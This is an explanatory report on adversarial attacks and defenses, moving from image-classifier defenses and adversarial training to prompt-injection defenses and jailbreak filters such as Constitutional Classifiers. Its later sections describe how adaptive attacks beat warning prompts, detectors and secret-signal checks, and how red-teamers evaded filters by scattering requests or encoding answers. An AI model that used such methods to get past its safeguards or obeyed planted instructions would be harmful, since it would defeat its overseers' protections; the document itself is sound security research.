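| Compression, cropping and rebuilding | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

*Four of the ICLR 2018 defenses, without training on attacks. Source: Athalye and colleagues.*

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. They found that the generator can produce adversarial examples too, so a perfect version of the defense would pass these to the classifier unchanged. The real version finds the closest picture only approximately, which disrupted the attack. It succeeded 45% of the time.

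The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defense's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

### Detecting the bad inputs

Some defenses tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Some used a second neural network to detect tampering. Others compared statistics of the picture or of the classifier's internal activity, and two checked whether the classifier's answer changed when they blurred the picture or added randomness.

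Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present, because the attack was stronger than the ones in the original tests. One detector caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

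Some methods did well against attackers who didn't know about them. One gave the classifier an extra category for adversarial examples and trained it to put them there. It caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier with the extra category included, aiming for a wrong digit. They succeeded every time, and the average change they had to make to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

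When the detector is a separate network, an attacker can combine it with the classifier and fool both together. Carlini and Wagner wrote a formula that acts as a single classifier with an extra class for inputs the detector flags. They could then run an ordinary attack on the combination. This works because a detector made from a neural network has the same weakness as the classifier it protects.

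Another detector depended on a peculiarity of its test data, the MNIST digits. Its designers had found that adversarial digits contain patterns that natural digits lack. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the edges of the images. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border, the difference between adversarial and natural images disappeared.

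Blurring failed for the simpler reason that an attacker could treat it as one more layer of the network. One method replaced each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it, which removed 80% of adversarial examples when the attacker did not expect it. But image networks already perform the same kind of operation in their layers, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the network together as one longer network. Their attack needed no larger a change to the image than it did without the blur.

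The most successful method detected adversarial examples by switching off random units in the network and measuring how much its answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first direct attack failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the defense would have seemed sound. They then changed the attack to fool many randomly thinned versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. This report classes the defense as narrowed. Carlini and Wagner called it the only method they had not completely broken and considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

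### Stacking weak defenses

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues defeated all three combinations of defenses they tested. People combine defenses in the hope that, if each catches some attacks, several together will catch nearly all of them.

Feature squeezing was the most carefully designed of these defenses. It compares the classifier's predictions for the original picture, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, then rejects the picture if the predictions differ too much. Reducing the colors removes small changes spread over many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels, so together they should catch both kinds of change. In a test on MNIST with two standard attacks, the designers' detector was right 99.74% of the time.

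For every picture they tried, He et al. found a change that fooled the classifier in the same way in all three versions. On MNIST, the attack needed an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone and 1.38 for an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the combination did worse than its stronger part, color reduction. The attack needed an average change of 0.601 against the combination and 0.945 against color reduction alone.

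A second combination used a general classifier together with specialists that each knew only some of the digits. The combination rejected a picture when their combined confidence was low. The attack had to change a picture only 6% more to fool this defense than to make a single network give a wrong answer with similarly high confidence.

He et al. also combined three detectors and rejected an image if at least one flagged it. This raised the average change an attack made to CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible.

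Stacking defenses helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Suppose three detectors each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three together will miss only one attack in a thousand, but if they always miss the same attacks, the combination is no better than any one of them. He et al. measured this overlap by building adversarial examples against one detector and testing them on the others.

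| Built to evade | Also evaded Gong's detector | Also evaded Metzen's detector | Also evaded Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

*How often adversarial examples for one detector also fooled another on CIFAR-10. The names are those of each detector's first author. Source: He and colleagues.*

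An example that evaded Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always evaded Feinman's as well, so adding Feinman's helped very little. These figures understate the problem, because the attacker was not yet trying to evade all three. To do that, He and colleagues used gradient descent to lower the highest alarm among the detectors, which leads toward inputs that all three miss. Combining defenses can still help if they have different weaknesses, but the designer has to show that they do by attacking the whole combination.

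### Better tests, same failures

By 2020, nearly all new defenses were tested against some kind of adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. To find out whether the defenses had improved too, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from leading machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. For each defense, they wrote down where they expected it to fail, which attacks did not work, and which one did. They also contacted the designers. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

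Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were too weak. Some papers reused a method that had broken an earlier defense but did not adapt it to the new one. Others stopped the attack too early or optimized a score that did not match what the attacker needed.

One defense, k-Winners Take All, broke the gradient on purpose. It kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture could alter which signals survived, so the loss changed in jumps and the gradient at a single point was a poor guide to the wider trend. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. The designers had combined the method with training on attacks and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 0.16%, far below what training on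 attacks achieves by itself.

Another defense was based on the assumption that adversarial examples are unstable. It added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the logits shifted too much. This works on standard attacks because they produce pictures that are abnormal in one of two ways. Attacks that make the smallest possible change leave the picture very close to the boundary between two classes, so noise easily moves it back across. Attacks that push the picture as far as possible into the wrong class make the network unusually confident, and noise noticeably reduces that confidence.

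Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture of another class and altered the attack picture until its logits matched those of the ordinary one. The detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught only 17% of these. When the attack also accounted for the detector's noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged adversarial pictures less often than genuine ones.

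A third defense trained several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about a picture, so that a few wrong answers would not change the final label. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to half of the full range, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy that high is impossible against a competent attack, because the attacker can turn every picture the same flat gray, and a classifier with ten equally common classes would then be right only 10% of the time.

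The cause was a series of exponentials and logarithms in the code, which produced rounding errors in the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and changed the score their attack optimized. With changes to each pixel limited to the usual 8 steps on the 255-step scale, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, and accuracy fell below 5%.

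One of the thirteen defenses gives each class a fixed target point, and the network chooses the class whose target is closest to its internal description of the picture. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Moving the picture's description directly toward the target of a wrong class lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

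Attacks that were already standard broke some defenses. One defense compressed each image of a digit by keeping only its strongest frequency components. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, which was implausible because people start to read a digit differently after about 25 changes. The designers had built adversarial examples for an unprotected network and then compressed them, without attacking the compression and the network together. Tramèr and colleagues attacked both together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defense.

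Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to his title question, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, to be "undeniably" yes. He welcomed researchers' attempts to break their own defenses, but concluded that the defenses were "failing in just the same way as before". He was most worried that the papers argued at length that their defenses did not rely on making the gradient hard to follow, when they did.

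The pattern has continued since then. Sabre looked strong because a bug masked its gradients, and in the 2025 tests, language model defenses again did better against weak attacks than against adaptive ones. Randomized smoothing avoided this problem because its robustness is backed by a proof. Training on attacks was the only approach from ICLR 2018 that held up without a proof.

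## Why did training on attacks survive?

*Adversarial training* attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In the first version, networks often learned to disable the attack instead of resisting it. A stronger attack solved that problem in 2017, and the resulting defense has held up in independent tests since. In 2020, even the first version turned out to work after a small change. The successful versions run a new attack on the current network at every training step, and the network cannot easily disable that attack.

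### One step along the gradient

The earliest attacks took too long to compute for regular use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the much cheaper fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient only once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the picture and y is its correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient ∇L, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε.

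Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the network at every training step and minimized the average of its loss on the original and altered pictures. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained on random changes of up to the same size still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as picking out the noisy copies that are hardest to classify.

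*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied training on single-step attacks to ImageNet. The network trained this way had 74.5% accuracy under a single-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was less than one percentage point lower than the ordinary network's. But an attack of the same size that took ten small steps cut its accuracy to 3.0%, barely above the ordinary network's 1.8%.

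Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the difference in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can reduce its loss on single-step attacks by resisting them, or by bending its loss so sharply around each picture that one gradient step fails to find an effective attack. The second option is gradient masking, which the training produced here unintentionally. Tramèr and colleagues compared it to reward hacking, because the network scores well on the training measure without becoming robust.

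The evidence came from swapping attacks between networks. Single-step attacks built against an ordinary ImageNet network made it misclassify 69.6% of pictures, while those built against another ordinary network made it misclassify only 43.8%. For the network trained on attacks, those built against another network worked better, causing errors on 36.3% of pictures compared with 26.6% for attacks built against the trained network itself. The attacks built against the trained network also caused fewer errors than usual on undefended networks, so training had weakened the attack itself.

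### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a definition of what a robust network should achieve:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ∈S</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the picture and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner part searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, which is an attack. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst loss as small as possible, which is training. If the worst loss were low enough for every picture, no allowed attack could succeed.

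Nobody can solve the inner search exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*, the repeated small steps described in the first section. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 and changed each pixel value by at most 8 in total.

Suppose the next training picture shows a cat, and one of its pixel values is 120. The attack may move this value anywhere between 112 and 128. It first shifts every value by a random amount, which might put this one at 117. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, each step adds 2, so the value reaches 127 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 129, so the attack cuts it back to 128. Each step changes all 3,072 values, and the attack then recalculates the gradient because the best direction can change.

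Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the finished picture, which is still labeled "cat". When the original picture comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated network. Each round takes seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the work of ordinary training.

The method would fail if the search often missed much more damaging changes. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different changes, but the losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

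Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on multi-step attacks and gained nothing. They suspected their network was too small, and Mądry and colleagues' experiments support this. Very small networks trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label, while larger ones became more robust. The main CIFAR-10 network trained this way got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it got 45.8% right.

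Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the CIFAR-10 network and found 47% accuracy under attack. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists it at 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the original figure. Multi-step adversarial training has therefore held up against small changes of the kind it trains on, although many of the attacks still succeed.

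### The single-step method returns

By 2020 most researchers considered single-step training ineffective. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it work by starting the step from a random point near the picture instead of from the picture. They tested the resulting model with a 50-step attack that restarted ten times.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Minutes |
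|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8, from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10, from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16, from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps, same fast training techniques | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |
| Seven steps, as in 2017 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 2017 network has a different design, and its score comes from a weaker attack. Source: Wong and colleagues.*

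Training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 12, a speedup of about 400 times, but most of that came from faster training techniques and a different network. With the same techniques, multi-step training took 69 minutes, about six times as long as single-step training, and its accuracy under attack was 4.6 percentage points higher. The fastest run reached 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes. On ImageNet, a 12-hour run reached 43% when the attack could change each value by 2, and 30% when it could change each by 4.

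Wong and colleagues also checked that their method was not masking the gradient again. They used an exact calculation that does not depend on any attack, and found that small MNIST networks trained with the single-step method were safe on 96.8% of digits from changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, compared with 96.7% for multi-step training.

With this method, however, accuracy under multi-step attack can suddenly drop to zero during training, a failure Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*. This happened when the step started from the original picture, and also when the step was twice the allowed change. Stopping just before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy in the first case. The details of the random start also matter, because Tramèr and colleagues had tried one in 2017 with a smaller range and a smaller step, and it did not protect against strong attacks.

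Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied attacks, because a step from the original picture moves nearly every value by the full amount. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start makes the average change shorter, and a single gradient is more accurate over a short distance. This would explain why the random start helps less when the attacker can make larger changes. At a limit of 16, single-step training with a random start gave 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for multi-step training.

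*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes training a network without the random start. Whenever the network collapsed, the researchers switched to multi-step attacks for a few batches of pictures, then returned to single-step attacks. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while a comparison run with random starts eventually collapsed. The random start is therefore not the only way to keep the attack working.

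### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues had tried to stop the network from weakening the training attacks built against it by adding attacks built against other, fixed networks. This worked well against attacks transferred from other networks, and their network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no direct access to it. But Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a multi-step attack built directly against such a network reliably defeats it. Such an attack can exploit the network's own weaknesses, which the training had not removed.

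Adversarial training survived partly because it searches for the current network's weaknesses at every training step. When the network learns to handle one change to the input, the search finds another. Training a language model to refuse a fixed list of known jailbreaks doesn't adapt in this way. The search also has to be good enough that the network can learn to resist attacks more easily than it can learn to make them hard to find. The original single-step method didn't meet this requirement.

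Adversarial training follows the gradient to find attacks, so it needs a useful gradient, unlike the defenses that hid it. If the gradient stops being useful, the defender can detect this by running a stronger attack during training, as in the recovery experiment.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench retests published networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network on its list classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used a large network and 300 million computer-generated training pictures. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack.

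| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Best networks on the leaderboard. Sources: RobustBench for the first two rows, Bunzel for ImageNet.*

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The attack in this test is weaker because it can change each value only half as much. The newest networks on these leaderboards date from 2024, but researchers still train networks on attacks. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies ImageNet networks trained on three-step attacks.

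Add-ons have been less reliable than the training itself. *MeanSparse* (2024) added an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal signals, and reported record robustness without loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. A network with this add-on scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that used a smooth approximation of the operation cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's score without it. RobustBench shows the same result for a second CIFAR-10 network and for one trained on CIFAR-100. The 62.12% on ImageNet also comes from a network with this add-on and was measured only with AutoAttack, so it may be somewhat too high.

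Scores on this test may never reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts a ceiling that more computing power would not raise. People who were shown the altered pictures that the paper's best network had misclassified got many of them wrong too. Some of the allowed changes evidently alter what a picture shows, so a wrong answer is not always due to a flaw in the network.

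### What it costs and what it leaves open

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network makes about twelve times as many errors as the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5% accuracy according to Bunzel. The gap on that list is only about one percentage point because the ordinary network it includes is an old one. On ImageNet, the best robust network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks average 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10.

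*Generalist++* (2025) reports that the amount of computation required also still limits adversarial training on large datasets, and it used three attack steps instead of ten on ImageNet to save time. Its networks of a common mid-sized design classified only about 65% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly.

The protection is also narrow. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on changes of one fixed size became robust only to that size, so they varied the size during training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on slightly larger ones. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on attacks that cap the change to each pixel value gives limited protection against attacks with a different cap, such as one on the total length of the change.

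Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, and methods that do have greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures under this threat model. One such network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is proven to classify at least 32.24% of pictures correctly under any allowed attack, but it classifies only 44.73% correctly when they are unaltered.

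## Do warning prompts and filters protect language models?

The most obvious defense against hostile text is to tell the language model to ignore it. Developers have also trained models on known attacks, used detectors to screen their inputs, and added secret test signals that an attack should disturb. All four defenses worked well against fixed collections of attacks but badly against attackers who adapted to them.

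Large trained filters have done better. They make it slow and difficult to find a jailbreak that works on every question, though people and programs have still found some. Against prompt injection, developers get the best results by assuming the model will be fooled and limiting what can happen next, but systems designed this way complete fewer tasks.

### Attacking twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses built on these four ideas. Each automated attack ran in a loop: it proposed some hostile texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, kept the best and used them to propose new ones. The researchers ran the loop in three ways:

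- *Gradient-based attacks* use the gradient to estimate which changes to the words would help. They are less reliable than on images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but an attack on text has to replace one word with another.
- *Reinforcement learning attacks* use a second language model to write the hostile texts, and training rewards it for the ones that work.
- *Search attacks* have a language model rewrite the most successful attempts and keep the versions that score better.

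The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand.

The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and the attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. The success rates therefore show what a well-equipped attacker can do rather than what a typical user will do. Because the rates come from different benchmarks, they can't be used to rank the defenses.

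Two of the warning-prompt defenses try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and reads material that may contain planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. People in the contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

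One successful attack presented the hostile task as something the assistant had to finish before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the hostile task looks like part of that request. More generally, a language model receives the warning and the hostile text in the same stream of words, and nothing forces it to give the warning priority. A third defense, RPO, searched automatically for the most protective prompt wording, but the reinforcement learning attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

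Training on known attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test. These methods train on attacks prepared in advance, whereas successful adversarial training for image models generates new attacks against the current network at every step.

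The four detectors were separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe. At least three of them were small language models, fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The search attack got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector could not block them without also blocking many real notes. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem here or for image classifiers in 2017.

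Other defenses check for attacks with a secret signal. Data Sentinel gives a test model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. Data Sentinel's designers trained the test model against attacks meant to evade it, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The main model then carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

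MELON, the other secret-signal defense, runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it and used instructions that took effect only in the first run.

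| Defense | Idea | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Warning prompt | Search | over 95% |
| RPO | Warning prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Search | over 90% |
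| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Secret signal | Search, knowing the defense | 95% |

*Adaptive attacks on ten of the twelve defenses. Source: Nasr and colleagues.*

People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together succeeded on all of them. A defense for a language model can therefore pass a strong automated test and still fail when people attack it. Against image classifiers, by contrast, a short program that follows the gradient beats any human attacker.

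Most of these defenses were supposed to keep attack success rates near zero, and by that standard they fail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defense, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### From word lists to trained filters

A filter can also check the model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any answer that contains a forbidden word or phrase. Suppose a developer wants to allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Forbidding "mustard" blocks both. Forbidding only "mustard gas" still blocks a history lesson about the First World War, and it misses a recipe that uses the chemical name or is in another language. Adding words to the list catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

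Filters against verbatim copying compare a model's answer with a store of protected text, such as copyrighted books, and block any long exact match. A computer can check for exact matches perfectly, and an answer that wasn't copied will rarely match a long passage by chance. But the filter misses translations and copies with one word changed in every line, and the owner of the text usually cares about the content as well as the wording.

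*LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes *syntactic* filtering, which depends on the form of the text, from *semantic* filtering, which depends on its meaning. Filtering by meaning requires something that can interpret text, so developers now use language models as filters. A trained filter can recognize mustard gas under another name, but it is also a neural network, and attackers can search for inputs that it misjudges.

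### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training cannot tell which answers are wrong, so one leaked answer is much less useful to them than a jailbreak that works reliably.

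They built the filters in four steps:

1. They wrote a *constitution*, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category.
3. Software translated and rephrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also produced new attacks.
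4. They fine-tuned one model to check the user's input and another to check the output.

The output filter updates its estimate of the answer's harm after each *token*, a word or part of a word, and stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold. If Anthropic identifies a new danger, it can add a category to the constitution and generate new training examples.

For the first test, Anthropic invited people to *red-team* a prototype, or attack it on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some obtained harmful information, but none got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128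 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The test was static, though it included attacks designed to get past such filters.

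A public challenge in February 2025 provided a harder test. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. The participants had two advantages over a real attacker: an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week.

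### Judging the question and answer together

An answer may be harmful only in combination with its question. "Use the second one, but double the amount" could refer to cake recipes or explosives, and a filter that checks only the answer cannot distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this by telling the model to answer in a code that uses only harmless words.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had got past the 2025 design. Some scattered a forbidden request across a long, innocent-looking text and asked the model to reassemble it. The input filter didn't flag the pieces because each was harmless by itself, and if the model also disguised its answer, the output filter didn't flag that either.

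Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which judges the question and answer together while the model is writing the answer. They compared it with their own rebuild of the 2025 design by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. They took an average of 27 hours to find a method that got answers to all eight questions from the older design, while only one person managed it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

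The exchange classifier took 50% more computing to run than the older filters. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed by putting a lighter filter in front of it. The lighter filter checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which makes the decision. The lighter filter can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computing and does not lead directly to a refusal.

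In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As a language model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to score harmfulness. The protected model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

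The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines the scores of both. The probe and the filter make less similar mistakes than two separate filters do, so combining their scores catches more attacks, an advantage that the combined image defenses of 2017 lacked.

| System | Relative cost of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
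| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Four versions of the filters. Source: Cunningham and colleagues.*

The final version uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the 2025 design. Anthropic estimates the extra computing at roughly 1% of what it takes to run one of its larger models. The final version refused 0.05% of real requests. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073%, so the newer techniques account for only a small part of that drop.

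### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. In this test, that meant a single method that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. One method, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six of the eight, so the filters did not block every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak may still exist.

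The small numbers also make it hard to say how much safer the final version is. If it were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, assuming the finds are independent. The tests also had different participants, and some had different questions and prizes.

A result like this also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the official program found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

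Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack. The attack's only feedback is whether the filter flagged each attempt. Because it sets off many flags, Davies and colleagues recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each conversation separately.

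Developers had some reason to hope that jailbreaking a model would make it less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise requests and answers, and found that one cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and the other cut it to 32.3%. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) confirms this for the automated attack. On three Claude models, the attack evaded the latest deployed filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

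Constitutional Classifiers are therefore a partial fix. They have raised the effort a universal jailbreak takes from very little to many hours of skilled work or a noisy automated search, but a determined attacker can still succeed.

### Can any filter be perfect?

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can catch everything. The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are messages that take little computing to lock but a larger, fixed amount to unlock. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers widely believe.

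An attacker can hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The language model has enough computing power to open it and follow the instructions. To be worth using, the filter must need much less computation than the model, so it cannot open the puzzle in time. Ball and colleagues prove that the filter cannot even distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. This holds for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough and any filter that runs significantly faster than the model.

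The proof shows that a model with this weakness can exist, not that current models have it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, as in 2016, when one was used to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They also prove versions of the result for more powerful filters, but in these the model actively cooperates with the attacker.

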